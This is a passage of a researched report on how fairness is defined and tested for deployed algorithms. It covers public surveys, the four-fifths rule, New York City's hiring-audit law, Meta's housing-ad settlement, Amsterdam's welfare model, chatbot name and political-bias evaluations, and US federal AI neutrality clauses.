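Each of those studies limited people to definitions that researchers had chosen, except for the write-in option in the four-country survey. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training each spent about 95 minutes writing their own fairness criteria for a model that rates people's credit. They first described fairness in their own words. The researchers then explained eight standard metrics and helped them turn their ideas into 47 criteria that a computer could check.

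| Kind of criterion | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about what information the model may use | 18 | Leave out gender, foreign worker status and telephone |
| A standard metric, unchanged | 15 | Equal opportunity for unskilled workers |
| Standard metrics combined | 8 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity, both for gender |
| A new formula for outcomes | 6 | A limit on how many creditworthy people the model rejects, whatever their group |

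Standard group metrics can't express the 18 rules about information, because these metrics are calculated from the model's decisions. Counterfactual fairness comes closer, since it tests whether changing someone's gender would change the decision. But one participant also wanted credit history to count more than anything else, and no standard metric measures that.

Participants also wanted to protect people whom the law mostly doesn't protect. Of the 15 criteria that used a standard metric unchanged, only two were about age or gender. One participant set new age boundaries to protect people under 25 and over 65.

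Participants saw a list of everything the model used before they said what fairness meant to them, which may have encouraged rules about information. But the software's menus can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the 18 rules kept some information out of the model's training altogether. The software had no option for that, so the researchers had to program the check themselves. The proportions in the table aren't reliable estimates for the public, because the study had only 18 participants, mostly recruited through one university's channels.

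People at risk of discrimination have asked for things that are even harder to measure. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, collected 171 complete survey responses and held six workshops with groups including migrants, ethnic minorities and women at risk of social exclusion. Participants wanted a human to make the final decision and wanted the process to be flexible about personal circumstances. None of the 29 experts the researchers interviewed had mentioned flexibility. A fairness metric can't distinguish sensible exceptions from favouritism, and a bank that made many exceptions might get a worse score.

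Gibin and colleagues also had 48 stakeholders rank four quantities that a system could equalise between groups: the rate of positive decisions, the true positive rate, the true negative rate and accuracy. For financial decisions, the stakeholders ranked the true positive rate first, which corresponds to equal opportunity. They ranked equal rates of positive decisions, or demographic parity, below the alternatives for both finance and checking identity documents.

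This is close to the opposite of what Srivastava and colleagues found, but the tasks were very different. The stakeholders ranked general descriptions, whereas their participants looked at coloured figures. The application also matters, because an identity check is supposed to reject impostors, so there is no obvious reason to want it to accept the same share of every group.

### What lay users of a fairness tool notice and miss

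In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how far better software helps people judge fairness. They built a dashboard called FairAware for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The dashboard shows four measures, including demographic parity and the impact ratio, and combines them into an overall score using weights that the user can change. The data were invented and contained deliberate biases. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers spent about 17 minutes on three tasks.

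When asked to choose an attribute and name the group that fared worst, 42 of the 70 participants answered correctly. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", and 14 were wrong.

Few participants understood the fairness measures. The median score on a test of how the measures worked was 43%, up from 40% before the tasks. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to find the right group, but people who did well on the test were not. The dashboard shows the worst fairness scores on its front page and marks them with colours, so users can find the group without knowing what the numbers mean.

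That is enough for reporting a problem but not for choosing a metric. On this dashboard, the weights can change even who appears to fare worst, and a user who doesn't understand the measures has no good basis for setting the weights.

How well people thought they understood the metrics was only weakly related to their test scores (a correlation of 0.26). It was more closely related to how familiar they already were with fairness metrics (0.51). Human resources staff did no better than job seekers. The paper also makes a mistake in its own example of a misunderstanding, where it says that a high impact ratio means the algorithm is unfair. By its own definition, a low ratio suggests unfairness.

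Verheyden and colleagues recommend short comprehension checks and giving more weight to the opinions of people who pass. The checks are a good idea for interpreting answers, but weighting opinions by them is riskier. Saha and colleagues found that people with less education understand the metrics less well, so weighting would tend to discount the people who may have the most to lose from a bad system. It would be better to improve the explanations until more people pass.

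### Whether the public has a stable definition

I don't think the public has a stable preference for any one metric. Participants in the United States favoured demographic parity in one study and equal opportunity in another. The different applications could explain some of this difference. But changing only the display seems to have cut support for demographic parity in the cancer scenario from 73% to 45%, though the second group had only 20 people.

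Psychologists would call many of these answers constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on what the question presents. In the sessions run by Luo and colleagues, for example, most participants worked out what fairness meant to them by going through the model's list of information, and they often went back and changed their minds.

The results still suggest that people have views about fairness. Participants who answered at random would rarely have matched demographic parity, and the proportional split of the loan did well in two separate samples. People in several studies also objected to systems judging people on things that have nothing to do with the decision. Twelve of the 18 people in the credit study wrote rules about what information the model could use. A migrant in one of the workshops thought it unfair to get a lower rating than somebody identical in every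 other way. The Dutch hiring professionals whom Sarkar and Liem interviewed mostly approved of individual and counterfactual fairness, which express a similar idea.

This shared objection is a norm, and an engineer can't derive a group metric from it. Neither the employer with the hiring tool nor its critics could claim public support for the metric that suits them. It would be more useful to ask the people a particular system will assess, as Amsterdam did with welfare recipients. Presenting the same case to them in several ways would show whether their answers change.

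## How a fairness definition gets chosen for a deployed system

Lawmakers, practitioners and the public don't share one definition of fairness, but anyone who tests a working system has to pick one. For software that screens job applicants, the metric came from an old federal guideline; for Meta's delivery of housing advertisements, it came from a lawsuit; and for a model that Amsterdam built to find welfare applications worth investigating, it came from the city's own policy.

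### How 0.8 became a software default

The 1978 guidelines said that federal agencies would generally regard an impact ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace how computer scientists turned that sentence into a formula. The key step was a 2015 paper by Michael Feldman and co-authors, which said that a dataset has disparate impact if

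P(selected | minority) ÷ P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

The formula turns what agencies treated as evidence into the definition of disparate impact. It applies to any decision, while the guideline covered only employment, and it compares two racial groups instead of several. It also divides by the majority's selection rate, whereas the guideline used the highest rate of any group.

The last change can reverse the result. The hiring tool from the worked example selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B. If B were the majority, the formula would give 45 ÷ 24 = 1.88, which passes. Under the guideline, B's impact ratio is 0.53 whichever group is larger. Some software avoids this problem by accepting only ratios between 0.8 and 1.25.

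Six of the seven fairness toolkits and products that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested an 80% threshold. One of them, Aequitas, passed any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25, and applied the same limits to metrics the guideline was not written for, such as false positive rates. Two of the products were for finance, although Watkins and colleagues found no evidence that regulators outside employment had adopted the rule. Audit-AI, a toolkit from the hiring software company pymetrics, wrongly called 0.8 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC".

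The exception was Fairlearn, which set no threshold. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one there, couldn't find it, and used the 80% threshold from IBM's toolkit instead. That is only one person, but others might well do the same, because a team with a deadline needs a number and 80% looks official.

The legal criticism is correct, because a ratio leaves out most of what a court considers. An engineer can still sensibly use the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8 to decide which results to examine more closely. The harm comes from software that labels everything above 0.8 as fair. In June 2026, Ferrara still used the rule as his example of the fixed threshold in standard practice.

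### New York City's metric without a pass mark

New York City adopted the metric but not the threshold. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The law's sponsor on the city council, Laurie Cumbo, wanted to curb unjust hiring practices and promote equality, according to *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 people who worked on or around the audits.

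The law requires an audit to assess disparate impact but does not specify how. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set the method in a rule, which requires an auditor to calculate the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. In the rule, DCWP explains that it chose these calculations because they are consistent with the federal guidelines of 1978.

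For tools that score applicants but leave the employer to choose the cutoff, the rule replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of all applicants. An earlier draft compared average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither version reliably detects bias, because both can miss differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median. The scoring rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them come from one group, members of the other group get interviews at a ninth of the rate.

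The rule does not stop an employer from using a tool, however bad its results are. In one of the rule's hypothetical examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". Three quarters of Hispanic men score above the median but only a quarter of Asian women do, giving Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The employer would have to publish that ratio but could keep using the tool.

Some of these ratios mean little because they are based on so few people. The same example has only 12 Asian women. In another of the rule's examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

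The EEOC has voted to rescind the 1978 guidelines, so the city's metric no longer has a federal rule supporting it. The formula still applies because the city wrote it into its own rule. But the law defines the groups as the categories that employers must report to the EEOC each year. The EEOC has also voted to stop collecting those reports, so the city may have to write its own list of groups.

### What employers published

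Few employers seem to have published an audit. In the study *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They spent up to half an hour on each, as a motivated applicant might. They found that 18 employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices the law requires for applicants.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't check that decision. The study calls this situation "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the study's emails,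 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Another had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York.

The sample came largely from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it offers little evidence about shops or warehouses. But a broader search had a similar result. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every published audit. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

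*Null Compliance* reports that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The results differ partly because one is a share of ratios and the other is a share of audits. If every audit covered 14 combinations of sex and race, and each ratio had an independent 5% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of the audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

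Even the published ratios are uncertain, because 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group:

selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

One of the city's examples has 390 black applicants, of whom the tool selects 170, and 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. The reported impact ratio is 0.84. If all 250 were black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool rejected them all and 1.27 if it selected them all. Across the real audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on the least favourable assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely to be true. If the people with missing data had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the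 share would be 28%.

The rule allows test data in place of real applicants' data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases, the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. With enough invented applicants, random scores will produce ratios close to 1 regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

### Reasons not to publish

An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 may be giving evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination. *Null Compliance* calculates that breaking the city's law could cost at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost much more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to keep a bad audit private. *Null Compliance* reports that auditors told the *Auditing Work* researchers some clients had done so. Auditors also thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the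 four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two categories, but nobody outside the company knows why.

These accounts suggest that the published audits are probably better than the unpublished ones, but they can't show by how much because nobody knows how many unpublished audits there are.

The New York State comptroller audited enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. DCWP had particular trouble when an employer neither disclosed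 its use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's announcement, which the local blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. These cases matter most because applicants who don't know about the software are unlikely to complain about it.

The city has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires, so it has an interest in telling employers that stricter enforcement is coming.

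### A tool that passed overall and failed job by job

A tool can also have a good impact ratio because the auditor combined data from different jobs. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as appetite for risk and processing speed. For each job, a model compared their play with that of the employer's existing staff and either recommended them or didn't.

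The company made fairness a testable requirement by accepting the four-fifths rule as its standard, and it tried to remove bias from each model before use. Overall, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio among these groups is 0.90, above the rule's threshold of 0.80.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position, as the federal guidelines intended. They counted a position as having an adverse impact only if its ratio was below 0.8 and chance was an unlikely explanation. By this test, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the models had recommended black and Asian applicants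 at the rate of the most successful group for each of these positions, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, explained the pattern to Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it looks like this:

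| Job | Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (A) |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 (B) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 0.90 (B) |

Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, but the combined total passes easily. New York's rule lets auditors combine data this way. Its first example audit uses a vendor's records from several employers, and the resulting tables don't separate the data by job.

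Dunham's headline slightly overstates the study's findings. The records end before New York began enforcing its law, so Bommasani and colleagues did not test any tool that had passed one of the city's audits. The overall figures that looked acceptable came from the vendor's own research, and their calculation confirmed those figures. They had no record of who could do the jobs well, so they couldn't check equal opportunity or say whether an employer could justify its model in court. About 60% of applicants hadn't given their race, and the study left out every position with fewer than 30 applicants who had given it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore expect that the true number of affected applications is higher, which seems right.

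They don't explain why models that the company had tried to correct still failed for some jobs. One plausible reason is that the applicants for a particular job differed from the people on whom the company had tested its model. If so, passing the test before launch would do little to predict the result a year later.

The study also found that 4% of people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions had been independent. Impact ratios don't measure this, so a company could equalise the selection rates of every racial group and still reject the same people for every position.

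### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, the owner of Facebook, had to meet a numerical limit. Advertisers on Facebook choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, and Meta's software selects which of those people see it. The US Justice Department alleged that Meta's system for housing advertisements discriminated by race, ethnicity and sex, and Meta settled in June 2022. According to Chien and colleagues, the settlement required Meta to stop using protected attributes to target these advertisements and to develop a system that didn't discriminate. Meta also paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size.

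In January 2023, the Justice Department announced the limits it had agreed with Meta. They reflect the norm that the people who see a housing advertisement should resemble the people who were eligible to see it. The metric, called variance in the agreement, is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another to make the two audiences match. By the end of 2023, variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of covered advertisements when Meta compared men and women, and for 81.0% when it compared racial and ethnic groups.

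This is a fairly loose version of demographic parity. Suppose half the eligible people are women and women account for 40% of the views. The variance is 10%, so the advertisement passes. But women see it at two-thirds the rate men do, an impact ratio of 0.67, which would fail the four-fifths rule. The limit is even looser for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the eligible audience and none of its members see the advertisement, the variance can still be only 10%.

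Meta didn't ask its users for their race, so it had to estimate it, which is why the agreement refers to "estimated" race and ethnicity. This may also be why the target for race was lower than the one for sex, though the announcement didn't give that explanation. Figures as exact as 91.7% and 81.0% look like results from tests of what the software could achieve. If so, the threshold reflects what was feasible for Meta more than what would be fair to people looking for a home.

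An outside firm checked Meta's figures, and the settlement kept the company under court supervision until June 2026. Basileal Imana and co-authors tested the new system by running their own advertisements and reported in 2025 that it reduced the variance. But advertisers paid more for each person they reached. The researchers also pointed out that the settlement counted views rather than people, and that it allowed Meta to close a gap by showing an advertisement less often to the group that had been seeing it more.

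### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had the most freedom to choose, because no law gave it a metric or a threshold. The city wanted software to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from migrant families, of childcare benefit fraud, and the scandal had brought down a government in 2021. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* got access to Amsterdam's model and published its history in 2025.

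The city started with the harm a mistake would do. Someone the model wrongly flags has to go through an investigation while waiting for money to live on. The city wanted no group to bear more than its share of these mistakes, so it compared how often the model wrongly flagged people from different groups. This measure is close to the false positive rate, which was central to the COMPAS dispute. Demographic parity would have made less sense because it counts justified and unjustified investigations alike.

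The model, called Smart Check, used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, not including gender, nationality or age. In its first tests, it still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, and most of the gap between nationalities disappeared on the old data.

When the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, with Smart Check wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

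Nobody can be sure why the bias reversed. The new applicants may have differed from those in the old cases, and some of the change may have been chance, because a short pilot produces few wrongly flagged people in any one group. The training data also left out wrongdoers whom caseworkers hadn't suspected, because it came from past investigations and caseworkers had decided whom to investigate.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, and the council opposed the project. Its members objected to software that treated people in need as suspects, and after the childcare scandal they had little reason to trust assurances that this model would be different. A better metric would not have resolved their objection, because equal false positive rates only spread wrongful investigations evenly, and the council objected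 to subjecting applicants to this kind of suspicion at all.

The council could only advise the city, which went ahead with the pilot despite the council's objections. The city abandoned Smart Check in late 2023, after seeing the pilot's results, and left the decisions to its caseworkers. This removed the model's bias, but the process may still be biased because the model had been trained on the caseworkers' earlier decisions.

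### What decided each choice

The table separates what is on record from what is a reasonable guess.

| System | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| New York's audits | The rule follows the calculation in the 1978 guidelines, and public comments changed how it treats scores | The city left out a pass mark because federal law already dealt with discrimination |
| pymetrics | The company treated the EEOC's four-fifths rule as its standard | It tested models on people unlike the later applicants |
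| Meta | The limits came out of a settlement with the Justice Department | The exact percentages reflect what the software could achieve |
| Amsterdam | The city chose to equalise wrongful flags, and stopped after a poor pilot | The council's opposition made it easier to stop |

In hiring, the existing four-fifths ratio had the most influence on the choice of fairness definition. A federal agency had used it for decades, so nobody involved had to show that it was the right ratio for software. This avoided a long argument, but it also let the vendor and the city adopt demographic parity without having to defend it against equal opportunity.

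The available data also favored a metric that wasn't based on errors, because employers don't know which rejected applicants could have done the job. Meta similarly knows who saw an advertisement but not who would have made a good tenant. Amsterdam could choose a metric based on errors because investigations had produced a partial record of who had broken the rules.

Legal risk forced Meta to accept a limit, but in New York it gave employers a reason to hide bad results. That risk may now be spreading to the companies that make hiring software. Dunham reports that a federal judge has ruled that Workday, a large supplier of this software, can count as an employer under discrimination law when it screens applicants for its clients. Bana still thinks most of the legal risk lies with the company doing the hiring.

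The power to refuse mattered at least as much, and the people being assessed had very little of it. In New York, employers could decide that the law didn't cover them. Software vendors could withhold data an auditor needed, and one auditor in *Auditing Work* described vendors as the only adversary in the process. Applicants have a right to be told how to request another kind of assessment, but under the rule employers don't have to provide one. Amsterdam's welfare recipients had a formal say, but the pilot went ahead without their agreement.

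### Whether a survey changed any metric

Among these systems, there is no documented case of a survey ranking of values changing the metric. New York's rule gives the source of its calculations and lists the changes the city made after two rounds of public comments, but it doesn't mention a survey. Meta's limits came from negotiations between the company and the government. Amsterdam consulted an advisory council.

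Some official may have been influenced by a survey without saying so, but the surveys that compared professional groups came too late to have much influence on New York's law. The city council passed it in November 2021, while Khan and colleagues were still collecting answers, and Jakesch and colleagues published their survey in 2022. These surveys also didn't ask which metric to use, so they couldn't have settled that question.

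Comments from organisations with a stake in the result did change one metric. After the first round of comments, DCWP revised the calculation for tools that score applicants, replacing the comparison of average scores with a comparison with the median. The city says that employers, employment agencies, law firms, software developers and advocacy groups had all commented, but it doesn't say whose argument persuaded it.

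*Auditing Work* analysed the 46 comments from the last round. Thirteen came from civil society organisations, seven from software developers, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and three from employment platforms. Labour organisations were poorly represented, and only a few comments detailed what the rule would mean for job seekers. Civil society groups asked the city to drop the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision, because employers could use the test to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep the test, and the city kept it.

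## Fairness as a written requirement for chatbots

New York's auditors can calculate an impact ratio because a hiring tool selects or scores each applicant. A chatbot such as ChatGPT instead writes replies to whatever people type, which may be a request for a cover letter or a bedtime story. To make fairness a requirement, developers write down how the chatbot should behave, train it to behave that way and test a sample of its answers.

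### Why group metrics fit poorly

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) points out that demographic parity applies only when a system makes a classification decision. When a chatbot gives advice on a CV, there is no selection rate to compare across groups. There is also no record of who was "qualified", so an engineer can't calculate equal opportunity or predictive parity either.

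The developer often doesn't know which group a user belongs to. In 2024, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats, and a first name is only a hint about someone's sex or race. Answers also vary by chance, so if Melissa and Anthony ask the same question and get different answers, Melissa might have got Anthony's answer by asking again.

Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards a chatbot's user. Most earlier research concerned people a system judges, such as job applicants. Group metrics still work when a recruiter uses a chatbot to screen CVs, but they are of little use for checking whether a chatbot helps applicants equally well when they write their CVs.

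### From a written instruction to a test

OpenAI publishes its instructions for chatbots in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that each rule has an authority level. Users can't override hard rules, such as those against helping to make a bomb. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A user can ask for a one-sided speech, but the chatbot shouldn't give conservative answers just because a user's questions sound conservative. The February 2025 version also had a rule on fairness, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

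The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI is aiming for, usually up to three months ahead, so its current models don't fully comply. In March 2026 the company released a set of test scenarios that uses a few examples to cover as many of the document's statements as possible. Newer models complied more often, though OpenAI attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules.

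Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes two ways of turning written instructions into behaviour. One is the system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation. The other is reinforcement learning that rewards the model for answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. These standards apply to Anthropic's own platforms, and businesses that build products on Claude can give it different values.

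### Changing only the user's name

Eloundou and colleagues tested whether a user's name alone changes ChatGPT's answers. They took 1.1 million opening messages that ChatGPT subscribers had sent by early January 2024 and generated new answers as if the users had other names. A second model, GPT-4o, compared pairs of answers. It judged whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The researchers didn't tell it which answer had gone to whom. In trials where they did, it called nearly any difference harmful, often even after they had swapped the labels.

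The score subtracts the differences that chance would produce:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

For example, people ask for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a chatbot suggests education projects to 60% of women and 40% of men, and engineering projects to the rest. The answers given to a randomly chosen woman and man will fit the stereotype 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and reverse it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The net rate is therefore 20%, which is also the gap between the shares of women and men who get education projects. When only two answers are possible, the net rate equals the demographic parity difference. The grader allows a similar calculation for stories and advice.

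The net rate for gender on random chats was below 0.1% for the five newer models tested. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where it exceeded 2% for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and stayed below 1% for the others. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. Across four models, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after reinforcement learning than before.

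The results also depend on where the model gets the name. For GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory feature as when it came from a profile the user had written. The task figures are based on profiles, so they may understate the bias for people who use the memory feature.

To check the grader, the researchers had people rate a small sample of the same pairs. The grader's ratings had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.86 for gender, 0.67 for comparisons of black and white names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The grader's low figures for racial bias therefore deserve less trust than its figures for gender. The paper says that graders from other companies did not agree substantially better with people, but its table gives Meta's Llama 3.1 405B a correlation of 0.69 for the Hispanic comparison. The difference could be due to chance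 in such a small sample, but it's a reason to try more than one grader.

A test that changes only the name in a message leaves out other ways real users differ, such as their dialect and what they ask about. Eloundou and colleagues cite research on a difference that this kind of test can't detect. In that research, Poole-Dayan and co-authors found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to people described as having weaker English or less education.

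OpenAI added evaluations based on the study to its internal testing. Outsiders can't repeat the study on the same private chats, but the paper explains how to run similar tests with other names or profiles.

### Testing for political slant

A year later, OpenAI used a language model as the grader in a test of political bias. For OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), researchers wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

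- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

The worst bias scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. Even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score zero.

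OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. This figure is low partly because few people ask about politics. If one question in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would equal 1% of the answers to political questions.

In *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*, Edwards (2025) argues that the paper reveals a different aim from the objectivity OpenAI advertises. His headline fairly describes one of the five faults. Most of the five concern tone and coverage, so a polite, balanced answer could pass even if its facts were wrong.

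Anthropic tests for even-handedness by sending a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as requests for persuasive essays defending each party's health policy. The model counts as even-handed if both answers have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the answers.

| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
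|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 97% |
| Grok 4 | Yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 94% |
| GPT-5 | No | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Yes | 66% |

The top four are too close to rank. GPT-5's lower score is also hard to interpret, because Claude had a system prompt with instructions to be even-handed and GPT-5 had no system prompt. Both companies have since released newer models, so the scores only describe the models tested in late 2025.

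Anthropic separately counted how often models acknowledged opposing views and how often they refused requests. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Opus 4.1 refused 5% of requests and Sonnet 4.5 refused 3%, while Llama 4 refused 9%, the most of any model.

GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers and agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time. Graders who agree may also miss the same problems.

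Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because the study measured perceived slant, which is not one of OpenAI's five faults. A developer still has to decide whether "neutral" means that an answer follows the company's rubric or that readers on both sides find it neutral.

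Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. Suppose one user asks for the evidence that people are warming the climate and another asks for the evidence that they aren't. An accurate model will give the first user a stronger case and therefore score lower on even-handedness. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, so someone has to decide which questions are settled before the score is meaningful.

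### Neutrality in US government contracts

The US government has tried to write neutrality into its contracts. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, with two principles for language models that agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires nonpartisan tools and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This ban on developers depends on intent, as disparate treatment does in discrimination law, so an unintended slant might not violate it.

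*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget, tells federal agencies how to apply the order. Contracts must address both principles, and vendors must supply documents such as a summary of the model's training and risks. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. They may ask what a vendor changed to comply with any other government's rules, which would seem to include a state's discrimination law. The memo doesn't specify a metric or a passing score. It expires after two years unless the office extends it.

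Agencies then put the memo into practice. In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) said that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause. Will reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to the clause's "unbiased AI principles", among other things.

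The final clause mostly drops that term and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design and train a model that prioritizes accuracy and objectivity and indicates uncertainty. They have seven days to report a material change that makes the model's outputs more biased. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

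The GSA thus kept most of the truth-seeking principle and dropped the wording on neutrality. This suggests that companies found neutrality harder to promise than truth-seeking. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and no agreed way to measure it. Supporters of a neutrality rule can reply that both companies measured political bias anyway, but the two tests measure different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

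The clause also lets the government run its own automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content", and anything else it chooses. The government can stop using a model at any time. A contractor can't check its model against a test it hasn't seen, so the government can enforce neutrality without specifying what it requires. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

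The GSA's change in wording doesn't repeal the order or the memo. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in late October the Pentagon issued guidance to its acquisition leaders supporting both principles. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable.

### Public judgments on OpenAI's rules

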